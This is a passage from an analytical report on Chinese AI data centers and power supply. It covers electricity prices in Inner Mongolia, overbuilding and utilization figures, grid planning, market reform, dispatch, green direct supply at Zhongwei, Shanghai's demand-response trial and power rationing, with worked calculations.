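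The central government can also hold up a project at the licensing stage. The Information, citing two people involved in the conversations, reported that Chinese officials told some of the country's largest technology companies to build new data centers in specific places where authorities could see more of what they were doing. Companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licenses. If the report is right, the government can slow down private companies without formally refusing them anything, and a state AI project might benefit more from those delays than from faster permits of its own.

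### What Inner Mongolia offers

Electricity is Inner Mongolia's main attraction. China Daily gives a price of about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kWh for green power, and a UCloud employee in Ulanqab gave an even lower figure of 0.32 yuan to Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, an article in the state-run Global Times. At 0.35 yuan, a data center that draws a steady gigawatt would pay

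8.76 billion kWh × 0.35 yuan/kWh ≈ 3.1 billion yuan a year, or about $460 million.

A discount of 0.1 yuan per kWh would save the campus about $130 million a year. At Epoch AI's cost ratio, the campus would need about $38 billion of capital, or $7.6 billion a year spread over an assumed five years. The discount would therefore reduce annual costs by less than 2%. Cheap power is a good reason to choose Inner Mongolia over another province, but it does little to make AI affordable overall.

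Some claims about the savings go too far. Yicai's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* cites an Alibaba Cloud manager who said that a data center in Ulanqab can save 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with one of the same size in other cities. Even if Alibaba used all 9 billion kWh that the city's computing industry expects to use in 2026, it would have to save 0.56 yuan per kWh, more than the electricity costs. The claim could only be true of a much larger campus than any now running there.

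By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of over 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily. Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Zhang reports that the city's high-tech zone had signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan by October 2026.

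These totals include many projects that are still only planned. Trivium China (2026), a policy research firm, calculates that operating projects make up just 7.46% of Inner Mongolia's planned computing investment. Local officials can announce a signed project long before anyone has bought chips for it, so the totals reflect ambition more than actual computing capacity.

In October 2026, 22 projects with nearly 30,000 workers were underway in Ulanqab's high-tech zone. Many of the companies there are private, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Local governments competing to attract data centers would welcome a state AI project, but they also offer land and cheap power to private companies, which weakens the case for a state advantage.

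### Guizhou's early start

Guizhou, a mountainous province in the southwest and long one of China's poorest, launched a strategy in 2014 to become the country's center for big data. In 2016 the NDRC made it the first national pilot zone for big data. The province attracted Huawei, Tencent and the data center for Apple's iCloud service in China.

TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* reports that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, helped by data center investment, while its wage growth was second to last among Chinese provinces. Data centers can raise growth without raising wages much because they are expensive to build but employ few people once they open. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University doubts that they create many other local jobs. Residents near Huawei's data center were more positive,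 citing new roads, more trade and steady work.

Guizhou also has one of the heaviest public debt burdens in China. In 2024 it ranked 30th in the country for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to GDP. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a May 2026 article from an Australian policy institute, says Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centers and presents the province as the clearest case of overinvestment. The debt is weaker evidence of overinvestment in data centers than it looks, because Guizhou has also borrowed heavily for roads, bridges and other infrastructure, and it was poor before it built any data centers. Its record does show that a province can host data centers for a decade and still be heavily in debt.

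### Half-price power for Chinese chips

In 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia began offering large data centers up to 50% off their electricity bills if they used Chinese chips. Data centers that use chips from Nvidia or other foreign suppliers don't qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China subsidies reduce bills*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), and technology companies had complained that the Chinese replacements used too much power.

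Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity* quotes the Financial Times as saying that Chinese chips are 30–50% less power efficient than Nvidia's H20. They therefore need about 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work, so halving the price offsets the extra cost even in the worst case. At Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 50% discount would cost whoever funds it about 1.5 billion yuan a year for each gigawatt of steady demand.

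Local governments pay these subsidies partly to compete for large projects, and they were also offering cash incentives, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*. The 2024 action plan had ordered them to end their own electricity discounts for energy-intensive industries, without making clear whether these include data centers. Beijing has a reason to be lenient, because the discounts help it replace foreign chips.

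The companies' complaints suggest that they received the subsidies simply because Chinese chips had made their electricity bills too high. The Strategist instead treats the subsidies as further evidence of weak demand for data centers.

### Why officials overbuild

Local officials can benefit from building data centers that nobody needs. Construction adds to a province's GDP that year even if the building is never used, and officials who deliver growth are more likely to be promoted. By the time a data center fails to find customers, the official who approved it may have moved to another job. According to The Strategist, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power, and criticized officials who invest recklessly and are gone by the time the debts appear.

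Much of the local support also rewards building rather than use. The Strategist lists subsidies, tax benefits and reduced rents, which a developer can collect before it has many customers. Some governments do reward use, by issuing vouchers that companies can spend on computing. But Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than some poorer cities, so the vouchers may draw customers away from the places with the most empty space.

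Shaanxi joined the competition even though it is not one of the eight hubs. It built 22 large data centers and three big data parks with the help of subsidies, hoping to become a hub later.

A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments also tend to build without considering the market, because they expect government bodies and state-owned companies to buy the computing (Malay Mail, 2025). According to the report's review of government procurement documents, state investment in computing data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang.

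Some of the resulting data centers were poorly suited to AI. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites Chinese media investigations from around 2024 that found too much capacity, overestimated demand and operators without the skills to run complex AI work. The server company's project manager said many remote western sites still missed the 20-millisecond latency target in 2025. Many centers also mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, which makes their capacity harder to pool.

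Since 2026, provincial officials have had another reason to build data centers, even as the central government keeps warning them not to overbuild. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that Beijing now wants western data centers to use up excess wind and solar power. A province with too much solar power can therefore present even a half-empty data center as a way to use some of it.

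### How much computing sits idle

The best-known estimate is that Chinese data centers use 20–30% of their computing capacity. It comes from four unnamed sources in the July 2025 Reuters report, which does not say exactly what they measured. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* later repeated the lower end of the range, so the two articles are one piece of evidence.

The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cites an even lower figure from a state research center, which found that privately held servers used less than 5% of their central processors' capacity. Every server has these ordinary processors, so the figure is weak evidence of how heavily accelerators are used.

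Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, proposed separating three measures, according to Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). They are the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of computing that customers have rented, and the share that is steadily doing useful work. Suppose 60% of a data center's racks hold servers, customers have rented 70% of those servers, and the rented servers are busy half the time:

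0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 21%.

A data center like this could report a rate of 60% or 21%, and both would be correct.

| Figure | Date | What it measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2024 | Use of central processors in privately held servers | The Star |
| 20–30% | July 2025 | "Utilization", without a definition; estimates from four people | Malay Mail |
| At least 60% (target) | End of 2025 | Racks filled with equipment, nationwide | Chinese government |
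| 64% | October 2026 | Racks in operation, out of those built in Ulanqab | Zhang |

The government's 60% target is for filled racks, and a country could meet it with most of its accelerators idle. The 20–30% estimate therefore doesn't establish The Strategist's conclusion that China fell far short of the target. The Ulanqab figure probably overstates how much the country's computing capacity is used, because it covers one of the most successful sites and a rack can be in operation without doing much.

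The evidence for a glut in 2025 is still convincing. Governments canceled over 100 projects in the 18 months before the Reuters report, compared with 11 in all of 2023, and Beijing is unlikely to have ordered a national assessment without a real problem. The exact figure of 20% is much less certain.

### How Beijing responded

In its 2024 action plan, the central government tightened its 2021 rule against supporting new large projects where racks stood half empty. A city with data centers that have been open for at least a year should now, in principle, plan no new large ones while less than half of its racks are full. The government also wanted the hubs to use their computing capacity much more fully than the national average, but it set no numerical target.

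In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment, looked more closely at projects planned after March 20, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. According to a person familiar with the matter, it also wanted new projects to have a signed purchase agreement for their computing power and to meet a minimum utilization rate. These conditions address the incentive problem directly, because local officials can't meet them just by building. Meanwhile, the industry ministry worked on pooling spare capacity through the national computing network.

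Local governments evidently kept building data centers after the 2025 rules. In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumors of new guidance from the NDRC and the industry ministry on which types of data centers local governments could build. The ministries would have had little reason to consider new guidance if the 2025 rules had fully worked.

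### Did demand catch up in 2026?

Demand for computing grew quickly in 2026. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told a conference in November that demand was growing three times faster than supply, and that rentals in the first quarter were 62% higher than a year earlier. Xie works for a company that sells computing, so the first claim needs some caution. By the official count, China's AI computing capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026. If demand had grown three times as fast, it would have risen by more than 500%, far more than rentals did. Xie's two figures could still be consistent, because Xie puts rentals at only 5% of total supply.

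Ulanqab's electricity use is better evidence, because idle servers draw much less power than busy ones. The city expects its computing industry to use more than twice as much electricity in 2026 as in 2025. Some of the increase will come from new data centers rather than fuller use of old ones, but idle machines would not need that much power.

At the same conference, Zheng said that surplus and shortage existed side by side. Spare capacity is often the wrong size for a customer's job, sits idle outside peak hours, or is in a place with cheap power but few customers. Demand in 2026 therefore probably absorbed most of the modern capacity in good locations and left many small, old or remote data centers underused.

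Another glut is possible. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports a forecast by the energy research firm BNEF that the computing equipment in active use in China's data centers will more than double in five years. Trivium's figures imply that Inner Mongolia alone plans to expand more than tenfold. The forecast and the plan are hard to reconcile unless Inner Mongolia takes a very large share of the country's growth, so many of its signed projects will probably be late, shrink or never open.

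### Is overbuilding a head start?

Some people think the empty data centers will eventually be useful. Sixth Tone compares them to "dark fiber", the unused cables that telecommunications companies laid during the internet boom and that later businesses could use cheaply. Operators can refit old data centers for new services, and young companies in poorer regions can get cheap computing. One new data center in Zhengzhou, in central China, has reportedly given local technology firms free computing vouchers.

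Ulanqab's history supports part of this argument. Its officials discussed a data center with Huawei in 2013, and Apple signed an agreement to build there in 2018, years before chatbots led to a rush for computing. When demand surged, the city already had an industrial park, supporting infrastructure and experience with large data centers, which it would have started developing years later if it had waited for proof of demand.

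However, the comparison with fiber fits some parts of a data center better than others. Land, buildings, substations and network connections can last for decades, but accelerators lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A building designed for older cloud servers may also need new wiring and cooling before it can hold AI equipment. The grid connection provides only as much power as the grid company agreed to supply, so a developer that needs a gigawatt would still have to wait for most of it at a site with a 20-megawatt connection. Waiting also won't give remote sites the location advantage of Ulanqab, which is less than two hours from Beijing by high-speed train.

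For a state AI project, the most valuable underused data centers would be large sites with strong grid connections and room to expand. Local governments and state-owned companies control many of the underused centers, so the project could probably get these sites without outbidding private companies, though it would still have to fill them with new accelerators.

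## How the grid companies deliver and schedule power for computing hubs

A grid connection only limits how much power a data center may draw. Whether that power is available on a given evening depends on decisions that officials, grid companies and traders make on very different timescales.

| Method | When it operates | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid planning | Years ahead | Where lines and substations go | Planning ministries, provinces and grid companies |
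| Contracts and spot markets | Years to minutes ahead | Who buys power, and at what price | Mostly buyers and sellers |
| Dispatch | The day before to the last second | Which plants run, and how hard | Grid dispatch centers |
| Rationing | During a shortage | Which users must cut back | Local governments and grid companies |

The government could favor a state AI project through any of these, but help with one doesn't make up for failure in another. For example, a cheap power contract doesn't help a site where the substation has no spare capacity.

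### Building the grid before the data centers

Companies can build a large data center in 8 to 24 months, whereas planning, approving and building a substation takes three to five years, according to Zhao and colleagues. A grid company that waits for a firm order will therefore usually deliver the power late. Building early is risky too, because demand is hard to predict. Some data centers reach 80% utilization immediately, while others stay at 10–20% for years.

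China's grid companies have often built early in the hubs. In Ningxia, State Grid's regional subsidiary gets involved while local officials are still seeking investors, according to Chinese government media. Five 750-kilovolt substations now support the network around the Zhongwei cluster, and the network can give each data center a main supply and a separate backup. Wang, Xu and Liu (2026) describe a similar approach in Shaoguan, where Guangdong's grid company spent more than 650 million yuan on three substations for 22 computing projects.

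The government sets network charges to cover a grid company's approved costs plus a return. If a data center never uses its substation's full capacity, other electricity users bear much of the cost, so the grid company can afford to build before it knows how much power the data center will need.

State Grid's Ningxia subsidiary claims that it connects computing companies as soon as they sign up. Such quick connections are easier while loads are modest. Ningxia's data centers had a combined peak load of 467 megawatts by the end of August 2026, and Centrin Data is planning a gigawatt campus in Zhongwei that would roughly triple that load.

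### From quotas to prices

Before 2015, local governments gave most power plants a yearly quota of operating hours and an official price for their output. The grid company bought the electricity and resold it at another official price. A government that wanted to help a factory could give it a lower tariff.

In March 2015 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council began to replace this system with a reform known as Document No. 9. The government would keep setting the charge for using the wires, but generators and large users would increasingly negotiate the price of the electricity itself. Progress was slow until October 2021, when the NDRC responded to a severe shortage by moving all coal power and all industrial and commercial users into the market. It let contract prices for coal power vary by up to 20% from a benchmark, and removed the upper limit for energy-intensive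 industries.

The NDRC and the National Energy Administration extended the market to wind and solar power in February 2025. Until then, many renewable plants could sell at least part of their output at a guaranteed price whether or not anyone needed it at that hour. Now all of it goes to market in principle, and a plant receives a separate payment on an agreed share of its output:

payment per kWh = agreed price − average market price.

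If the agreed price is 0.25 yuan per kilowatt-hour and the average solar plant in the province earns 0.15, a plant gets an extra 0.10 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If the average rises above 0.25, the plant pays back the difference. Because the formula uses the provincial average, a plant that sells when power is scarce keeps what it earns above that average. Projects that started operating in June 2025 or later have to bid for their agreed price.

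A data center can buy power in two main ways. It can sign a contract for months or years, which fixes the price of a set amount. Or it can buy on a spot market, where the price changes through the day with supply and demand. Most large users combine the two. Suppose a data center has a contract for 100,000 kWh in a given hour at 0.30 yuan but uses 120,000 kWh, while the spot price is 0.50 yuan:

100,000 × 0.30 + 20,000 × 0.50 = 40,000 yuan.

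A data center's power contract sets who pays whom, but it doesn't reserve any particular electricity. If the contract is with a wind farm and the wind drops, the grid supplies power from other plants and the market settles the difference.

Data centers in Ningxia have signed multi-year contracts with renewable generators. The region's spot market was still on trial in September 2026. The delivered price for data centers there has fallen by about 0.042 yuan per kWh since 2022. Nationally, companies traded 328.5 billion kWh of green electricity in 2025, according to Alwihda Info's *China Advances Coordinated Development of Computing Power and Electricity Amid AI Boom* (2026), which reprints a People's Daily article. That is about 3% of the country's electricity consumption.

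Spot prices also give data centers a reason to move work to hours when power is plentiful. The NDRC's 2026 plan for AI and energy supports data centers' participation in markets for electricity, grid services and paid demand reductions, according to Chinese government media. In May 2026 Guangdong brought three large telecom data centers into its spot market, and software now prompts them to do more non-urgent computing when the price drops. The city of Yangzhou, in Jiangsu, opened a platform in October that shifts flexible work, such as AI training, to hours when power is cheap. The Chinese government says the platform covers 16,000 petaflops of computing, less than 1% of the national total.

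These schemes are small so far. Ningxia's pilot for hourly green power trading moved data backup and similar work to midday, shifting 10 megawatts of load, or about 2% of the peak load of the region's data centers.

The reforms have made it harder for officials to choose the price of each kilowatt-hour, but officials can still decide outside the market who may build a power plant and which industries get a discount. Ningxia's government set aside 1.5 gigawatts of wind and 500 megawatts of solar development for the computing industry, and provinces decide how much renewable output gets an agreed price. Shanghai's government plans to let computing centers use a specially low tariff for the hours of lowest demand that only large industrial users could get before.

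### Dispatch

The supply of electricity has to match demand at every moment. If it falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and a large enough drop makes plants and users disconnect automatically. Dispatch centers at national, regional, provincial and local levels prevent this, roughly as follows:

1. The day before, the center forecasts demand, wind and sunshine for each part of the day.

2. It decides which plants should run. Where there is a spot market, it accepts the cheapest offers that the lines can safely carry.

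3. During the day, it revises the schedule as the weather and demand change.

4. Automatic signals raise or lower the output of some plants to correct the remaining errors.

Dispatchers don't normally choose between customers. When a data center switches on more servers, it draws more power, and the dispatch center has to find enough generation to meet the demand. Dispatch priority would therefore help a state AI project very little on an ordinary day, although it could matter a lot in an emergency.

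AI data centers are also hard to supply because their demand can change suddenly. Zhao and colleagues report that a gigawatt center's demand can jump by 10 megawatts within about a millisecond. No coal plant can react that fast, so batteries or other equipment at the site have to smooth out the jumps. A sudden disconnection would be worse. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once, which cut demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts within seconds. Northern Hebei, where one of the hubs has its main cluster, could be vulnerable to something similar because wind, solar and other plants that connect through power electronics make up more than 81% of its installed capacity.

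### Ultra-high-voltage lines

An ultra-high-voltage line carries large amounts of power over long distances, at 1,000 kilovolts or more for alternating current, or 800 or more for direct current. The high voltage reduces losses. The current needed to carry a given power P at voltage V is P/V, and a wire with resistance R turns some of that power into heat:

loss = (P/V)² × R.

Doubling the voltage therefore cuts the loss on the same wire to a quarter.

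By July 2026 China had 43 of these lines in service and more than 380 gigawatts of transmission capacity between regions, according to State Grid figures cited in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a Global Times article. China's average demand is around 1,140 gigawatts, so the links could carry about a third of it if they all ran full. They never do, and spare capacity on a line from Ningxia to Hunan can't supply Shanghai. Even so, China can move a great deal of power across the country, which weakens the case that data centers have to move west to use western electricity.

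Many lines need coal plants as well as wind and solar farms. The line from Ningxia to Hunan comes with 4 gigawatts of new wind, 9 gigawatts of solar and 4.64 gigawatts of coal, according to Chinese government media. Four of the coal units are in Zhongwei, the same city as the data center cluster, and the last of them entered service on October 2, 2026. Each can produce up to 660 megawatts and change its output by about 2.3% of that per minute:

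660 MW × 2.27% ≈ 15 MW per minute.

Together the four can add 60 megawatts a minute when clouds pass over the solar panels. Their owner designed them to produce 11.8 billion kWh a year and expects them to support the export of another 22 billion kWh of clean electricity.

### Export the power or use it in the west?

Whether servers in Zhongwei compete with air conditioners in Hunan for electricity depends on the hour and on whether transmission lines can carry the power to Hunan.

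At noon in spring, western solar plants may produce more power than the transmission lines can carry. Grid operators then have to curtail the plants, leaving available output unused. Xinhua acknowledges that limited transmission has left clean power stranded in the west. A western data center that runs during curtailment doesn't reduce the east's supply, because it uses electricity that the lines could not have carried there.

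On winter evenings there is no solar power, and western cities, eastern cities and data centers all need electricity at the same time. Export contracts limit how much power the west can keep at those times, and eastern provinces would strongly resist changes to them. In Shanghai, for example, official figures for 2025 show peak demand of 42.16 gigawatts and imports from other provinces of up to 22.01 gigawatts. Local plants produced only 52.2% of the electricity the city used that year.

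Flexible computing work fits the western hubs best because it can run mainly on power that would otherwise be wasted. A training campus that keeps its expensive chips busy day and night would use surplus power at noon but compete with power exports in the evening, unless the west builds more power plants and storage.

The data centers still use little power compared with what is exported. The four coal units in Zhongwei alone can produce about ten times the average demand of the city's data center cluster. For now, data centers and exports compete mostly over future growth. A province that commits its next 10 gigawatts of wind and solar to the east will have less to offer a gigawatt campus later.

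### Direct green supply at Zhongwei

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) defines direct green supply as power delivered through dedicated lines instead of the public grid. National rules that the Chinese government introduced in 2025 require such projects to use at least 60% of their available output themselves and to meet at least 30% of the user's needs. The 30% minimum is low because officials expect the user to keep a grid connection for the rest.

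The best-known example is in Zhongwei, where Datang planned 1.5 gigawatts of wind power to go with its 500-megawatt solar plant. Four 110-kilovolt lines run from the solar plant to the data centers about a kilometer away. The solar plant was completed in April 2025, according to Chinese government media, and began supplying data centers about a year later.

Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) puts the annual demand of the cluster's existing and soon-to-open data centers at about 2.29 billion kWh. On average that is

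2.29 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 261 MW.

Two gigawatts of wind and solar look like far more than enough. But a plant's capacity factor, its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, is much lower for wind and solar than for coal. Zhu, Gu and colleagues, reporting for state television, put the solar plant's annual output at 970 million kWh:

970 million kWh ÷ (500,000 kW × 8,760 h) ≈ 22%.

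Datang and its local subsidiary have put the whole project's annual output at 4.14 and 4.3 billion kWh. Subtracting the solar output leaves 3.17 to 3.33 billion kWh for the wind farm, a capacity factor of 24–25%. Over a year, the project should produce about 1.8 to 1.9 times what the data centers need.

However, power can run short on many nights even when there is a surplus over the year. The table shows three possible hours, with a steady demand of 261 megawatts and assumed levels of sun and wind.

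| Hour | Solar (MW) | Wind (MW) | Surplus or shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny noon, average wind | 400 | 375 | +514 |
| Windy night | 0 | 600 | +339 |
| Calm night | 0 | 75 | −186 |

At night the wind farm has to run at more than 17% of its capacity to cover demand. Its average is only 24–25%, so it will often fall below 17%. Ten hours as calm as those in the last row would leave the data centers 1.86 million kWh short. A large battery could cover one such night if the day before was sunny, but a calm and cloudy week would require either several times as much storage or power from elsewhere.

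Jin Liang, deputy general manager of Datang's local subsidiary, told Chinese government media in July that wind would fill in for solar at night and provide green power around the clock. Wind could do this on most nights, but covering every night would require storage or the grid.

#### Is the wind farm connected?

Datang planned to connect the entire wind farm in June 2026, then moved the date to September. In August, Xinhua still described it as under construction. On October 10, Chinese government media in Ningxia reported that equipment at the two-gigawatt project was running steadily and that the wind power reached computing companies through the public grid. The report gave no connection date or figure for connected wind capacity. At least part of the wind farm is probably running, but the report isn't enough evidence that all 1.5 gigawatts are.

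The same report casts doubt on whether China's first large "direct supply" project for computing fits that label. If the wind power travels over the public grid, three-quarters of the project's capacity isn't direct supply under Shanghai's definition. Ningxia combines a physical connection to the solar plant with ordinary contracts for the rest. This is sensible because the grid company can supply power on calm nights and buy the surplus on windy ones, but it leaves the data centers exposed to the same shortages as other users.

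#### What direct supply saves

Jin also said that the dedicated lines cut losses from around 5% to under 3%. On 970 million kWh, a cut of two percentage points saves about 19 million kWh a year, or 2 megawatts on average. Zhao and colleagues report that the whole project should lower the data centers' price to 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20% below the local average. If that average is 0.45 yuan, the lower price would save more than the reduced losses do, roughly 200 million yuan a year on 2.29 billion kWh.

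Inner Mongolia's projects also still depend on the public grid. In Horinger, Huadian built 360 megawatts of wind and solar for data centers, which covered 43% of their electricity. Planned extensions would raise this to 86%. Ulanqab's project adds batteries and uses the public grid only as a last resort.

Demand in Zhongwei may soon outgrow the project. China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026) reported a load of 313.5 megawatts in May, double that of a year earlier. Data centers across Ningxia used 1.643 billion kWh in the first eight months of 2026, an average of 282 megawatts. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) describes a planned Zhongwei center with a gigawatt of computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2 and full load, that center alone would use 10.5 billion kWh a year, more than twice the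 expected output of all Datang's wind and solar plants there.

### Shanghai's trial

Having data centers use less power is an alternative to adding generation on calm evenings, when there is little wind or sun. State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary tested this in July 2026 with 16 data centers run by companies including Alibaba, China Telecom and GDS.

Wang and Li (2026) describe three methods, which the grid company used during the same period:

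- **Flexible load.** Operators adjusted air conditioning, cold storage tanks, batteries and some computing equipment.

- **Backup generators.** Data centers replaced some or all of their grid power with their own diesel generators.

- **Moving computing.** Operators sent work to data centers in other places.

Together, the data centers cut their demand on the grid by up to 97.8 megawatts within two hours. Of the 17 responses, 13 used flexible load, three used diesel generators and only one moved computing. Li (2026), in *Shanghai's computing-grid coordination marks a national first*, calculates that this reduction equals the maximum draw of almost 140,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the comparison could mislead because the operators did not switch off anything like that many.

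The cut was large for data centers but equaled only about 0.2% of Shanghai's 2025 peak demand. The city already has a much larger network of virtual power plants, which coordinate batteries, air conditioners, factories and other equipment so that the grid operator can call on them together. In summer 2026 they achieved a measured response of 1.65 gigawatts, according to China Daily's *Shanghai spearheads advanced digital electricity management ecosystem* (2026).

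The trial showed that the grid company can coordinate 16 data centers with different equipment, which is harder than coordinating one, but not that they would respond every hot evening or for longer than two hours. Moving computing work between regions looks especially immature. In an earlier Shanghai test in December 2025, operators moved work from 104 AI processors to Fujian within three minutes, but this reduced the local load by only 50 kilowatts. In September 2026, Fujian moved computing tasks from Fuzhou and Xiamen to Zhongwei in the two regions' first joint test of this kind.

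Money explains part of the reliance on cooling and generators. One virtual power plant operator reported receiving 6 yuan per kWh for a fast response in August 2025, among that year's higher rates, according to Chinese government media in Shanghai. For comparison, the estimated capital cost of a gigawatt of AI equipment, $7.6 billion a year, works out at

$7.6 billion ÷ 8.76 billion kWh ≈ $0.87, or about 6 yuan, per kWh.

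Even an unusually high payment would barely cover the cost of leaving new accelerators idle. Pre-cooling a building or using a battery costs much less. Pausing older chips or non-urgent work makes more sense.

Wider use also faces institutional problems. After the trial, Chinese government media reported that planners often don't match computing with power supply, that markets for this kind of flexibility are missing, and that the industry lacks common standards.

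### Orderly power use

If contracts, dispatch and voluntary cuts can't balance the grid, the government decides who must use less, a process officially called "orderly power use". Local governments and grid companies prepare a list of users each year, with the amount each must cut at each level of shortage. Under the NDRC's 2023 rules, paid voluntary reductions should come before compulsory ones. Disconnecting whole lines is a last resort, because it cuts off everyone on the line, including hospitals and homes.

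The national rules protect six broad groups:

- emergency services, government, the military, broadcasting, telecommunications and transport;

- equipment that prevents accidents in mines and chemical plants;

- hospitals, schools, financial institutions and major public events;

- water, heating and energy suppliers;

- households and farms;

- national key projects and defense companies.

The first users to lose power should include illegal projects, companies in industries the government wants to shrink, inefficient factories, other energy-intensive, polluting firms, and decorative lighting.

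Shanghai's plan for summer 2025 forecast a power shortfall of up to 1.7 gigawatts in extreme heat. The city promised never to restrict households and said it would first cut power to petrochemicals, chemicals, building materials, steel and other metals. The accompanying notice, issued under NDRC rules, required the grid company to use virtual power plants first for short gaps. July's data center trial would have covered about 6% of the forecast shortfall.

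#### The shortage of 2021

In September 2021, around 20 provinces restricted electricity. China had enough power plants, but coal was scarce and expensive. Because the government capped electricity prices, many plants lost money on every kilowatt-hour, so some ran less. Several provinces were also restricting factories to avoid missing their annual energy targets.

Factories in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Guangdong took most of the power cuts, with some running only a few days a week. In the northeast, the system failed to protect households. Wind output fell when coal plants were already short of fuel, and dispatchers in Liaoning disconnected lines with little warning to keep the grid from collapsing. Homes lost power, as did traffic lights in the city of Shenyang.

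The government ordered mines to produce more coal, and the October price reform let plants recover more of their fuel costs. Installed capacity is of little use to a state AI project if generators can't get coal or afford to buy it, even if officials order the plants to stay open.

#### The shortage of 2022

Sichuan gets about 80% of its electricity from hydropower. In August 2022, a drought cut hydropower output by roughly half during a record heat wave, while people were using more air conditioning. The province ordered industrial users in 19 of its 21 prefecture-level areas to stop production from August 15, and later extended the order to August 25. The companies affected included suppliers to Toyota, Tesla and Apple. Officials said the closures were meant to leave power for the public, but some residents, including those in the city of Dazhou, still had rolling power cuts.

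The Chengdu-Chongqing hub was six months old when the drought hit. Much of Sichuan's hydropower kept flowing east under long-standing export arrangements, even as State Grid sent as much power into the province as its lines allowed. Large dams on the Jinsha and Yalong rivers serve several provinces, and Sichuan's government had no authority to keep all their output. A western hub could face the same conflict between local needs and export commitments in a dry or windless year.

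#### Where data centers rank

The national list doesn't give data centers their own rank. They come behind households and hospitals, and usually ahead of steelworks and cement plants. A data center's exact place depends on what it does and how local officials classify it. One that carries telephone traffic or runs payments has a strong claim to protection. Shanghai also gives priority to companies in "strategic emerging industries", which could easily include AI. A private campus that trains models for a shopping app has a weaker claim, although a local government that spent years attracting it would probably try to keep it running.

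A state AI project could avoid this uncertainty if the central government named it a national key project. That would give it a real advantage over a neighboring private campus, but only during a power shortage, and only if local officials and dispatchers honored its priority when cutting power to a single gigawatt-scale campus could spare hundreds of factories.

Data centers have one more feature that could count against them. Because they have their own generators, officials can disconnect them without stopping their work, which makes them tempting to cut for an hour or two. A long shortage is another matter. A diesel generator burns around a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt campus would need

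1,000,000 kWh × 0.25 L/kWh = 250,000 liters every hour.

Over ten days, about the length of Sichuan's factory closures, a campus would use 60 million liters of fuel. No campus stores nearly that much, so trucks would have to deliver more every few minutes, day and night.

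## How large China's generation surplus is, and how much of it data centers can use

Generation surplus is the power China could produce beyond what existing users need at a given place and hour. It is hard to measure, so people who write about China's advantage in AI usually quote simpler figures, and they use "surplus" for at least four different things.

| What people call a surplus | Figure | Drawback |
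|---|---|---|
| Total generation | 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025 | Existing users already take it |
| Installed capacity above peak demand | 4,160 GW in October 2026, against a record peak of 1,557 GW | Nearly half is wind and solar |
| Curtailed wind and solar | 4.1% of available wind and 3.2% of available solar in 2024 | Comes in bursts, mostly in the west and north |
| Idle coal capacity | About 690 GW on average in the first half of 2026 | Mostly disappears when demand peaks |

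The first three rows are official figures or differences between them. The last is a calculation from official shares, explained below.

Total generation is the least useful of the four. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, put it at 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, roughly a third of the world's output. Spread evenly over the year, that is

10.6 trillion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 1,210 GW.

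China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) gives a lower generation total of 9.7 trillion kWh because it counts only the larger producers. Consumption was 10.37 trillion kWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The gap between generation and consumption is not spare electricity, since a grid can't produce power that nobody takes. The generation total shows that China can build and fuel power plants on an enormous scale, but a new data center needs electricity beyond what is already generated.

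Curtailed power is spare, but there isn't much of it. Wind and solar plants produced about 2.3 trillion kWh in 2025, 22% of China's electricity. The curtailment rates in the table are from 2024, and curtailment has increased since then. The government lets regions with good wind and sun curtail up to 10%. If the whole country had curtailed that much in 2025, it would have wasted about 260 billion kWh, an average of 30 gigawatts. At 5%, the average would have been 14 gigawatts.

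The largest data center clusters are near surplus power. Ma finds that they are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the highest curtailment rates.

### Why installed capacity misleads

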